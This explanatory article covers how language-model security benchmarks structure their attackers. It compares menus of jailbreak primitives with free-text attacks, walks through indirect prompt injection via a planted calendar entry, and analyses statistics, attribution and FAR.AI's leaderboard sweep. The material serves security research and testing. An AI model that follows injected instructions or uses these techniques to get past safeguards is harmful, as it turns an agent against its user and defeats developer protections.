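# Structured and free-text attackers in language-model security benchmarks

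## What an attacker in a benchmark is allowed to do

A security benchmark for a language model is a standard test in which one party, the attacker, tries to make the model misbehave and a fixed rule determines whether the attempt worked. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models, check whether a defence helps, and find weaknesses before outsiders do. Some benchmark designers give the attacker a list of defined moves, while others let it write any text. This choice affects which weaknesses the test can find and how much anyone can learn from a successful attack.

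### The parts of the test

The target is the language model under attack, together with any filters or other defences around it. It may be a chatbot or an agent, which is a model that can use tools such as an email client. The attacker is the program, model or person that tries to make the target misbehave, and the judge is the rule, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a system in which all three are language models. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the prompt and answer together. If the attack fails, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score, and writes another prompt.

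Judges of this kind make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 pairs of prompt and reply. GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 88% of cases. Llama Guard, an open model for detecting unsafe text, agreed in only 76% and missed 47% of the successful attacks. They chose Llama Guard because it labelled only 7% of harmless replies as successful attacks.

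An attacker that learns also needs a reward, a score for each attempt that it is trained to increase. The reward can differ from the judge's verdict. In *When LLM Meets DRL*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker called RLbreaker to make the target's replies resemble reference answers from a model without safety training. At test time, they used GPT-4 to judge whether the attack had worked.

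The last part is the query budget, the number of attempts the attacker may make against the target. PAIR sends at most 90 prompts for each forbidden request. GCG, an older method that uses the target's internals to optimise a string of characters, used about 256,000 queries in the same comparison. Without this number, it is hard to interpret the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases on which the judge records a success. *PathSeeker* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack on one target succeeded on 28% of the test questions with its best prompt template, and on 73% when a success with any of its five best templates counted.

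The attacker's budget should depend on the purpose of the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues against artificial limits because its aim is to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares several attackers, so it holds each to the same caps on text and running time.

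### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The attacker is the user, who is trying to get the model to break its developer's rules. A jailbreak benchmark usually supplies the forbidden requests, and the attacker has to find a way of asking. Chao and colleagues, for example, used 100 requests in ten categories, including physical harm and disinformation.

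In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in data that an agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page, to divert the agent from the user's task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attack is possible because language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart.

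AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues, is now commonly used to study these injections. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the count at over 900. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see, for instance, whether the stolen email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Researchers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check whether it is able to carry it out. Without this check, an agent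 that cannot book hotels would look secure against an attacker who wants one booked.

### Five levels of freedom

The action space is the set of moves the benchmark allows the attacker. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise Thursday's appointments. The assistant opens the calendar, where one entry came from a stranger's invitation. The entry's description contains a request to forward a harmless message, such as the office lunch menu, to the stranger. A program then checks the outbox to judge whether the assistant forwarded the message.

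The most restricted attacker replays a fixed attack. Someone wrote the calendar description before the test began, and every target receives the same words. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the attack becomes outdated. Nasr and colleagues complain that research on defences keeps reusing old collections of attack strings, which worked against some earlier model when they were published.

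A menu gives the attacker a list of primitives, each a single named technique. For the calendar entry, the list might include claiming urgency, posing as a colleague and translating the request. The attacker picks one or more, and software turns the selection into a description. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, works with such primitives in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's staff collected publicly known jailbreak techniques, added a few of their own, and combined them either at random or with an expert favouring those that seemed promising.

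A template fixes the wording except for slots that the attacker fills in. In the calendar case, these might be the user's name and the name of the model behind the assistant. AgentDojo's standard attack has these two slots, and Debenedetti and colleagues measured the effect of each. With neutral phrases in both, the attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases against GPT-4o. The correct names raised this to 47.7%, and a wrong name in either slot cut it to about 23%. Because the rest of the text stayed the same, they could trace the drop to the wrong name, but attribution (identifying which part of an attack caused its success) is usually harder.

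The next step up is a small programming language for combining edits, such as the one *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces for jailbreaks. Here the attacker writes a short program instead of ticking items on a list. For the calendar entry, it could translate the plain request, split the result into pieces, and put them in a fictitious agenda. The attacker is free to choose the order of the steps and the settings of each.

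A free-text attacker writes the whole description and may use any string. AgentDojo also allows this. To add an attack, a researcher supplies a function that takes the attacker's goal and can return any text for each place the attacker controls.

The order is only rough, since a long menu with many combinations can allow more attacks than a template with two slots. The gap between the two ends is still enormous. RLbreaker's learner chooses among five edits for at most five steps, which allows 3,905 different sequences. An attacker writing free text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10 to the power of 94 different texts of twenty tokens.

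RLbreaker's five edits are *rephrase*, *crossover*, *generate similar*, *shorten* and *expand*. A second language model, the helper, carries them out, so the same choice of edit can produce many different texts. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) studies a system of the same design, in which the learner outputs only the name of an edit and the helper is part of the environment. The learner's action is structured, but the text that reaches the target is not. If the attack succeeds after *rephrase*, the log shows which edit was used but not which of the new words mattered.

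### Where, what, and whether it may adapt

The threat model states what a realistic attacker controls and can see, including where the attacker may write. For example, a stranger who sends an invitation controls the description of one calendar entry and nothing else in the mailbox. AgentDojo marks the writable places with placeholders in the data, put where an outsider could plausibly write and where the agent will look during its task. In the formal version by Mao and colleagues, the scenario designates a writable span in external content, and the attacker's text replaces that span while the user's task stays the same.

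The location of an injection can change the result even when its wording stays the same. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70% against GPT-4o. Their attack succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, perhaps because outsiders control so much of what the agent reads there. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) treats location as a separate variable, testing 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks across two attack surfaces with the same scoring rules.

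A benchmark can limit what the attacker may write as well as where. It can make the calendar description the only writable place and still offer the attacker either a menu or a blank field. Some limits on the text also come from the attacker's actual situation, such as a 500-character cap that matches the real calendar's. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest adding length or format constraints to AgentDojo for this reason. A menu of twelve primitives does not reflect a real limit, since a real stranger could type something else.

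Whether an attack is adaptive is separate from whether it is structured or free-text. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's output, whereas a static attack is complete before the target responds. PathSeeker's attacker is structured and adaptive because it can choose only from named edits but uses feedback from the target to make each choice. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot without feedback from the chatbot, so the attack was free-text and static. Some studies use both modes in turn. The attackers that Mao and colleagues compare may learn from the target during a discovery phase, then get a single attempt at each new test case with no feedback.

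Mixing up these distinctions leads to wrong conclusions about causes. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences on AgentDojo and found that its static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while their own adaptive search exceeded 95% against both. Adaptation may not explain the whole difference, because the search also used a language model to produce new wording, so the attacker gained freedom and feedback at the same time. The result is strong evidence that the static test made the defences look safer than they were, but it cannot show how well an adaptive attacker would have done if limited to a fixed menu of options.

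An output format can also be mistaken for a structured action space. PAIR's attacker must reply in JSON, a standard notation for labelled fields, with its comment on the last attempt in the field *improvement* and its next attempt in the field *prompt*. A program can easily read the reply, but the *prompt* field accepts any prompt. Chao and colleagues steer the attacker with instructions built around logical appeal, authority or role-play, but nothing checks that the prompt follows them. PAIR is therefore a free-text attacker. A useful test for a structured action space is whether someone could write down the permitted contents of the field in advance.

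### How the two designs arose

Before 2022, people mostly wrote test cases by hand or filled in templates. Perez and colleagues used a language model to write them instead. Half a million questions that the model generated without guidance drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Training it by reinforcement learning, with a classifier's score as the reward, raised the rate above 40%, but its questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible". Others restricted what the attacker could do. According to *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Lee and colleagues' 2023 attacker could only replace words in a given pool of prompts. Attacks based on genetic algorithms applied ready-made edits at random, while RLbreaker (2024) used a trained learner to choose the edit. PathSeeker, from the same year, has two learners, one with five edits for the forbidden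 question and one with five for the text around it. Researchers still study the edit-choosing design. *TrailBlazer* (2026) restates RLbreaker's five edits, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues analyze the method component by component.

Chen and colleagues wanted RLbreaker to make edits that could change a prompt substantially, but they limited it to a fixed list because a learner that picked its own words would face what they call an "ultra-large" space, in which it is hard to learn anything. With five edits, the learner tries each one often enough to find out which earn the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. A fixed list also makes the results easier to interpret. If the email assistant forwards the lunch menu after an entry built from "urgency" and "translation", a tester can remove one of the two and run the case again. When a free-text attacker succeeds, the tester must first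 work out which parts of the text mattered. But that text may contain a trick that nobody had thought to put on the list, and an attacker confined to the list might never have found it.

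## What theory says about restricting the attacker

A free-text attacker can write anything a structured attacker can produce from a menu of options, because the menu's output is also text. The best possible free-text attack is therefore at least as good as the best possible structured one. But a benchmark records only the attacks found within a limited number of tries, and the best structured attack found can be better than the best free-text attack found.

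### The subset inequality

In the calendar example, let F be the set of all texts that fit in the entry's description field, and S the set of texts that the menu's software can produce. Every text in S fits in the field, so S lies inside F. Write p(x) for the probability that the judge records a success after the assistant reads text x. With a 500-character cap both sets are finite, so some text in S has the highest p of any text in S. That text also belongs to F, so the best text in F must do at least as well:

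max p(x) over S ≤ max p(x) over F

The same holds in every test case, and so for the average over all of them.

A structured attacker may also miss the best text on its own menu, which can only lower its expected score. That score is therefore a lower bound on worst-case vulnerability, the success rate of the best text anyone could write. If a structured attacker succeeds in 30% of cases, the best free text would succeed in at least 30%. A tester can't learn anything about free text from a score of zero, because no success rate can be lower.

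The argument is older than attacks on chatbots. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made it for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, where an attacker makes small pixel changes to cause a wrong label. They defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst case and the result of that attack. Their stronger search cut one defence's accuracy from 75% in its original evaluation to below 10%. For another defence, adversarial training, their upper bound on worst-case accuracy stayed at about 47%.

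In those experiments, the old and new attacks could alter the pixels by the same amount, so the gap came from poor search. A menu adds a second source of error because it leaves out some attacks. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to handmade jailbreak templates in *RL-JACK*. More tries or a better learner can close the gap caused by poor search, but not the one caused by missing attacks.

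The inequality fails if the menu offers something that the blank field does not, such as the ability to change the sender's name when the free-text attacker controls only the description. It also applies only to recorded successes, which include the judge's mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected recorded rate as the true rate times the judge's hit rate, plus the rate of failed attacks times the judge's false-alarm rate. With a 7% false-alarm rate, a target that never misbehaved would show 7% success, so the recorded rate would not be a lower bound on its real vulnerability.

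### What a limited number of tries changes

Suppose a menu has ten tactics, and one works 20% of the time while the others never work. An attacker that picks a tactic at random for each try succeeds on 2% of tries. Suppose also that a free-text attacker, which has to come up with the idea first, succeeds on 1%. If tries are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

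| Attacker | Success per try | Within 20 tries | Within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 2% | 33% | 98% |
| Free text | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| Menu, after the defender patches all ten tactics | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Free text, after the same patch | 0.3% | 6% | 45% |

Before the patch, the menu attacker leads at both budgets, even though the free writer could have typed the winning tactic word for word. The menu attacker leads because whoever wrote the menu had already narrowed the search to ten tactics and included a good one. The lead would grow if the menu attacker learned from its results, since after its first success it could repeat that tactic, which works on one try in five.

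The patch reverses the order of the two attackers. It might involve training the assistant on examples of all ten tactics, which would also stop much of what the free writer used to find. But at 0.3% a try, the free writer would still have a 45% chance of getting through within 200 tries, while the assistant would score perfectly on a benchmark limited to the menu. Free-text testing could also miss the weakness, since 55% of tests with 200 tries would end without a success.

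These figures hold only if the tries differ. If the menu's software always produces the same wording for a tactic, and the target always gives the same answer to the same text, ten tries exhaust the menu and the next 190 add nothing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They had sent the same encoded request 100 times to a model whose settings left almost no randomness, so the 100 recorded attempts amounted to one. They then increased the randomness and reran everything.

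The simple formula also uses the same p for every test case, but p is rarely the same across cases. The menu attacker's 2% average could come from one case in ten where a random tactic works on 20% of tries, and nine where no tactic ever works. It would then level off at 10% of cases, however many tries it gets. The free writer, which succeeds on 1% of tries in every case, would be behind after one try but ahead after 20, even without any patch. The effect can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' corrected data, their encoding succeeded on 4.7% of single tries against a Llama model with a published defence. If that rate held for every request, 100 tries would break 99% of the harmful requests, but they broke only 67%.

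*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one. In this model, the share of cases still unbroken after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. A small α means many cases are nearly immune. If an attacker has broken 60% of cases after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the model predicts 84% after 1,000 tries, while the simple formula predicts almost 100%. The paper's forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average.

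They also measured a reversal like the one in the example. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character-level edits did worse than a rival attack, ADV-LLM, with one try per request, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. The attack that gained from the larger budget was the one more restricted in its edits. A tester therefore cannot tell from the ranking at one try which design will do better at 200.

Comparing attackers with different budgets is even more misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for one method and 31% for the older GCG. The first method drew 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The researchers then sent unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes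 its answers very random, and recorded success on 83% of the requests.

Some of those successes may be the judge's errors, because false alarms accumulate over repeated tries. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would record at least one success in 200 harmless replies 87% of the time, the same as the free writer's result in the table. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests produced 100% success under a check that only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model assessed the answers.

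### Learning from one reward

So far the attackers have had fixed success rates. An attacker that learns has to solve the credit-assignment problem as well.

In the earlier example of a menu of ten tactics, the learner has used each tactic about 20 times after 200 random tries. The good tactic has succeeded about four times and the others never, so ten running averages are enough to identify it. The chance that the good tactic fails all 20 of its tries is about 1%.

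Now let the learner write a description of 300 tokens and receive one number at the end: one for success, zero for failure. A standard training rule for this situation, called REINFORCE, adjusts the model in proportion to

(R − b) × the gradient of log π(y | x)

Here R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the usual reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes text y for case x. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the logarithm of this probability is a sum of one term per token. R − b multiplies every term, so if the description succeeds, training makes all 300 tokens more likely, including a greeting that had no effect.

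Over enough examples, the greeting's adjustments cancel out because the greeting also appears in descriptions that fail. But at a 1% success rate, 200 tries provide only about two successes to learn from. Newer training methods share the problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that the widely used GRPO also gives every token in a response the same credit, and calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter texts.

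Chen and colleagues tried the token-by-token design before settling on RLbreaker's set of edits. Their learner built a suffix for the harmful question one token at a time, until the attack worked or the suffix reached its maximum length, and it scored zero. This is evidence only about one setup with a limited training budget, since Perez and colleagues' free-text attacker did learn. Their attacker began as a language model whose questions sometimes drew an offensive reply, so training had successes to build on.

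A menu only partly solves the problem. An attacker that applies five edits in a row still has to work out which of them mattered, and if a helper model does the rewriting, poor wording can make a good edit fail. More options also mean fewer tries for each, which may be why Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that a larger menu did worse than a smaller menu it contained, given the same amount of training.

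### Marginal lift as an experiment

A tester can run an experiment to find out which primitive caused a success. The usual estimate is the marginal lift, which is the success rate of attacks that include a primitive minus the success rate of those that do not. If the tester includes the primitive at random, the two groups of attacks otherwise differ only by chance, so the lift estimates the primitive's average effect, as in a randomised drug trial.

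Suppose a tester generates 1,000 variants of an attack and adds "urgency" to a random half. With urgency, 30 of 500 succeed, or 6%. Without it, 15 of 500 succeed, or 3%, so the lift is 3 percentage points. Its standard error is the square root of (0.06 × 0.94 / 500 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 500), or about 1.3 points. The 95% interval is the lift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.4 to 5.6 points. So 1,000 attacks are just enough to show that urgency helps, but its effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly tripling the success rate.

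With most lists, the tester has less data per primitive than this. If each of the 1,000 attacks uses three primitives drawn at random from a list of 67, each primitive appears in only about 45 attacks. With the same success rates, the interval would run from −4 to 10 points. Even if none of the 67 primitives had any effect, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level.

The estimate is biased when primitives are not chosen independently. Suppose that posing as a colleague raises the success rate from 2% to 12% and urgency has no effect. An expert thinks the two work well together, so 80% of the attacks with urgency also pose as a colleague, compared with 20% of those without it. Attacks with urgency then succeed 10% of the time and the others 4%. Urgency's measured lift is 6 points, all of it due to posing as a colleague. FAR.AI's measured lifts may have this error, because an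 expert chose some of the combinations.

An attacker that learns can produce the same distortion in its logs. If it saves a primitive for targets that have resisted everything else, the primitive will appear mostly in hard cases and look less effective than it is. A tester can correct for this by comparing attacks with and without the primitive that are otherwise alike in every relevant respect, provided the log contains both kinds and records those respects. If urgency never appears without the colleague, for example, no analysis of the log can separate their effects.

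Zhang's survey includes a proof that such logs can leave even the direction of an effect unknown. The argument applies, for example, if the email assistant runs in one of two versions at random, the log does not show which, and the attacker adds urgency only against the second. If every attack succeeds, the records are equally consistent with urgency raising the success rate by 50 points on average and with urgency lowering it by 50, because nobody has seen how the first version responds to urgency or how the second responds without it.

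To isolate a primitive's effect, a tester can restore the mailbox to its earlier state and run the case again with and without the primitive. With free text, the tester can also delete a sentence that looks important and see whether the attack still succeeds. But deleting the sentence can give a different result from replacing it with a neutral one, and if the sentence appears in only one attack, the test measures its effect only for that attack. When attacks are built from a menu of primitives, the tester can average over hundreds that share the same primitive.

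Even when techniques are assigned to attacks at random, a technique's lift is an average over whatever else the attacks contained. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time if it uses both translation and splitting, and 2% of the time otherwise. If each technique is added to a random half of the attacks, translation has a lift of 4 points, which is the average of an 8-point effect with splitting and no effect without it.

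To find such interactions, the tester has to look at pairs, and 67 primitives form 2,211 pairs (67 × 66 / 2). With three primitives per attack, 1,000 attacks contain each pair 1.4 times on average. There is some evidence that few pairs matter, but those that do are hard to find from lifts alone. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of all ordered pairs of twelve edits in which only a minority of combinations did better than their parts.

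A lift also depends on the target. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied two ingredients separately on the same Llama model. Against a defence in which the model itself checks the request, changing the encoding raised the number of harmful requests that got through from 7 to 67 out of 100. Against a separate filter, the change that mattered was varying the text from try to try, which raised the number from 13 to 57. A ranking of primitives from one of these systems would mislead a tester who used it on the other.

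### A game with listed skills

Lift assumes a fixed defence, but a defender who knows the list can prepare for it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a game in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*. An intent is something harmful that the attacker wants help with. A skill is a way of disguising it, such as metaphor or role-play. The attacker draws an intent, combines it with k skills from a list and turns the result into a prompt. The target model answers, and a filter checks both the prompt and the answer before blocking the answer or letting it through.

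In the general version, the attacker's payoff is the importance of the intent times the usefulness of the answer, or 0 if the filter blocks the answer. For their main results, Wu and colleagues simplify the payoff to 1 for any answer that gets through and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is then the attacker's success rate when both sides play optimally.

The defender has c units of effort to spread over all pairs of an intent and a skill combination. One unit on a pair blocks it every time, and half a unit blocks it half the time. Effort against one combination may also protect against others, to a degree set by a transfer matrix. The attacker knows how well each combination is protected and uses the least protected one for each intent. Wu and colleagues prove that this attacker does at least as well as one that always uses the same skill or one that searches with feedback. The proof uses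 another form of the subset inequality, that an average over several combinations cannot be better for the attacker than the best of them.

Without any transfer between combinations, the value of the game is

1 − (c / M) × p_max

where M is the number of skill combinations and p_max is the probability of the most common intent. Since the attacker looks for the weakest combination, protecting an intent means protecting it equally against all M. The defender does best by spending the whole budget on the most common intent.

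With four equally likely intents, ten skills and a budget of two units, an attacker who uses one skill at a time has an M of 10 and succeeds 95% of the time. If the attacker uses pairs of skills, M rises to 45 and the success rate to 98.9%. With more skills and longer combinations, M soon exceeds any realistic budget.

Wu and colleagues therefore propose that the defender mislead the attacker. The defender could let some requests through but return harmless, useless answers, so that a well-protected combination looks weak. If the attacker is deceived, the defender needs to protect only one combination per intent, and the formula no longer depends on M. In the example, the attacker's success rate falls to 50%. In their experiments, this defence cut the attacker's main score by 40% to 71%, but they produced the effect by directing the attacker to the best-protected combinations and did not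 test whether a real attacker would believe the false signals.

Their experiments on the attack used ten skills, including poem, haiku, metaphor and cooking instructions. The score was the share of attempts that got past the filter and produced an answer useful for the hidden intent. On GPT-3.5 it rose from 0.20 with two skills to 0.31 with five and 0.45 with ten, and reached 0.50 with pairs. The theory predicts an increase, but the attacker sent five test prompts for every combination of intent and skill, so a longer list also meant more tries. The theoretical model has no query budget. Its attacker knows the weakest combination from the start, which rules out the case where a longer list makes a good attack harder to find.

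The model's other large assumption is that the attacker chooses from a fixed list of skills. Every prompt with the same intent and skills has the same chance of being blocked, so changing the wording or the order of the skills does not help. The attacker also cannot invent a skill. If it found one that the defender had not prepared for, and no protection carried over from the others, it would succeed every time and the formula would no longer apply. Wu and colleagues extend the model to allow for answers that become less useful as the attacker adds disguises. In that version some finite number of skills is best, but the attacker still chooses them from the list.

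The effect of the list's length depends on the transfer matrix. A model that has learned to refuse a harmful request written as a poem may well refuse it as a haiku. If protection carried over completely from every combination to every other, M would drop out of the formula even without deception, and the attacker in the example would again succeed 50% of the time. Wu and colleagues assume no transfer to get a cautious estimate of the risk, and they do not measure how much transfer occurs in real models.

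## Large sweeps over structured attacks

To measure the success rates assumed in the calculations above, a tester can have software assemble thousands of attacks from a list, run the same attacks against every target, and count which techniques appear in the successes. FAR.AI did this in June and July 2026 for its AI Security Leaderboard, which compares how well the safeguards of leading models resist jailbreaks.

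### FAR.AI's list of 67 primitives

The *AI Security Leaderboard* covers dangerous requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI's list contains 67 primitives. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for instance as a gap to fill in a fictitious technical document. The 21 augmentations, such as a persona or a claim of authority, support the request without containing it. The 17 transforms change the form of the text by encoding it or turning it into an image. The remaining 6 are follow-ups, which are fixed messages that the software sends after the model's first answer. FAR.AI rewrote most of the publicly known techniques because companies patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks.

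FAR.AI calls a combination with all its settings filled in a variant. Each variant has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. Transforms are limited to one because chains of them tend to produce text that the model cannot read. Each of the 21 augmentations can be on or off, which gives about 2.1 million sets, and the choice of core strategy raises this to 48 million. After including transforms and follow-ups and removing invalid combinations, FAR.AI counts more than 10^8 variants.

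The testers drew two samples from this space, each split evenly across the core strategies. Software picked 1,000 variants at random. One experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their faults) specified another 500, choosing which personas, encodings and follow-ups to add.

The full test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each domain. Half ask for specific technical information that is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and half are openly harmful. Running 1,500 variants on all of them would take 540,000 attacks per model, so FAR.AI used three stages:

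1. Every variant faces 8 requests from each domain, and goes forward in a domain if it works on at least 4.
2. The survivors face 24 different requests from that domain, and again have to work on half.
3. Those that remain face all 72. A variant that works on at least 75% of them, or 54, is a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The first stage takes 60,000 attacks per model, a ninth of the full number. The high final threshold suits the threat, since someone trying to build a weapon has many questions and needs an attack that keeps working. It also keeps a few badly chosen requests from determining the result.

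### Random draws and an expert's choices

FAR.AI counts a variant in its totals if it is universal in at least one domain.

| Model | 1,000 random variants | 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

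Per variant, the expert did 12 times as well as chance against Grok and 26 times as well against Gemini. A structured benchmark's score therefore depends heavily on who chooses from the list.

To see whether the expert had found different weaknesses or only more attacks on the same ones, FAR.AI calculated each pool's average success rate in each of the five domains for the two models that failed. The two sets of ten averages have a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. FAR.AI concludes that the expert sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed. The correlation is good evidence that a random sweep alone can show in which domains a model is weak. But both pools use the same 67 primitives, so the correlation provides no evidence about weaknesses that need a technique missing from the list. A strong filter on one domain would also raise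 the correlation, because that domain would rank last for almost any attacker.

FAR.AI charts ten primitives in more detail, labelled by number instead of name. The chart gives each primitive's marginal lift and the shares of random and expert variants that include it. The expert used five of the primitives far more often than random search did, and all five have positive lift. The expert left out the other five, which have lifts near zero or below. FAR.AI calculated the lifts from the random pool alone, where primitives vary independently, so the chart avoids the bias that arises when an expert pairs favourite techniques. That bias could affect a second chart, which shows how the lift of six techniques changes between models and domains, because FAR.AI presents that chart as describing the expert's jailbreaks.

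Each lift in the first chart is only a few percentage points, which seems too small to explain the jump from 6% to 77% on Grok. If the averages include the two models that never failed, they understate the effect on the others. The 75% bar can also turn a modest rise in the success rate into a large rise in the count. A chart of single primitives also cannot show interactions between them.

### A judge that misses jailbreaks

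Three evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer from 0 to 1. The first rates how fully the answer complies, the second how relevant it is to the request, and the third how much of the harmful content on a prepared checklist it contains. To count as a success, an answer must score at least 0.75 on each of the first two and at least 0.5 on the third.

FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check this judge. The judge's verdicts matched the team's labels on 89% of them. The judge wrongly recorded a success for 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. The miss rate was 28.5% before the team relabelled the 84 answers on which judge and human disagreed. The team did not relabel the answers on which they agreed, so relabelling could only improve the judge's figures.

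With a 75% bar, a miss rate of this size can exclude attacks that almost always work. If it applied evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, and one that worked on 95% of requests would score 73% and be excluded. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of the jailbreaks, even an attack that worked on every request would score 67%.

This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It cannot be the whole reason, because ten of the expert's variants met the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The judge must miss fewer successes with some attacks than with others. Companies also guard biology more closely. Between 81% and 100% of the biology requests with no jailbreak added were blocked before the model wrote anything.

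The judge's errors probably do not change the order of Grok and Gemini, since it missed similar shares of the jailbreaks on both, 23.0% on Grok 4.3 and 24.7% on Gemini. The miss rate is unknown for the models with zeros. The red team checked 200 answers from two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks for the judge to miss.

### The price of finding one jailbreak

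The dollar figures in the table describe an imagined attacker who draws variants at random and has FAR.AI's software. This attacker tries each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The survivors get a full test of 103 attempts, which is enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The estimated cost is

price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy

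The quick first test saves most of the money. If one variant in ten passes it, the average variant takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts instead of 103. Without the quick test, the estimate for a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5 rises from $102 to $719. Adjusting the other settings also changes the dollar amounts, but not the order of the models.

The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicates, because ten successful variants of one idea give an attacker fewer chances than ten unrelated successes. FAR.AI measures the overlap of two variants as the number of primitives they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Variants made of A, B, C and A, B, D share two of four primitives, so their overlap is 0.5. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two pools and counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5.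 Many of them are probably closely related, because the expert added the same trusted primitives to one core strategy after another. With free-text attacks, a tester could not calculate this overlap without first deciding how to divide each text into parts.

### What the zeros mean

For a model with no successful attacks, the formula would give an infinite cost. FAR.AI replaces this with a bound based on the rule of three. If 1,000 random draws all fail, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. In a space of 10^8 variants, up to 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failed attempts make that many unlikely, but the rule does not apply to those attempts because the expert did not choose at random. FAR.AI gives the same bound of $14,200 for every model with no successful attacks, even though the formula includes each model's price per attempt,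 so the bound is a rough marker at best.

The bound also covers only static attacks. FAR.AI excluded every adaptive method because searching against the live target for thousands of variants would have cost too much. FAR.AI says these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that scored zero.

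To meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, a model must not reliably give dangerous help in response to any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use. Passing does not guarantee security, as FAR.AI states and the subset inequality implies.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is real. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models failed against only a few percent of single prompts, but against 11% to 16% of attacks that adapted over a conversation. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a dedicated team that broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, though with increasing effort. Neither set of tests included the two models that scored zero here. The companies have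 also introduced newer models since July 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* already lists some from all four.

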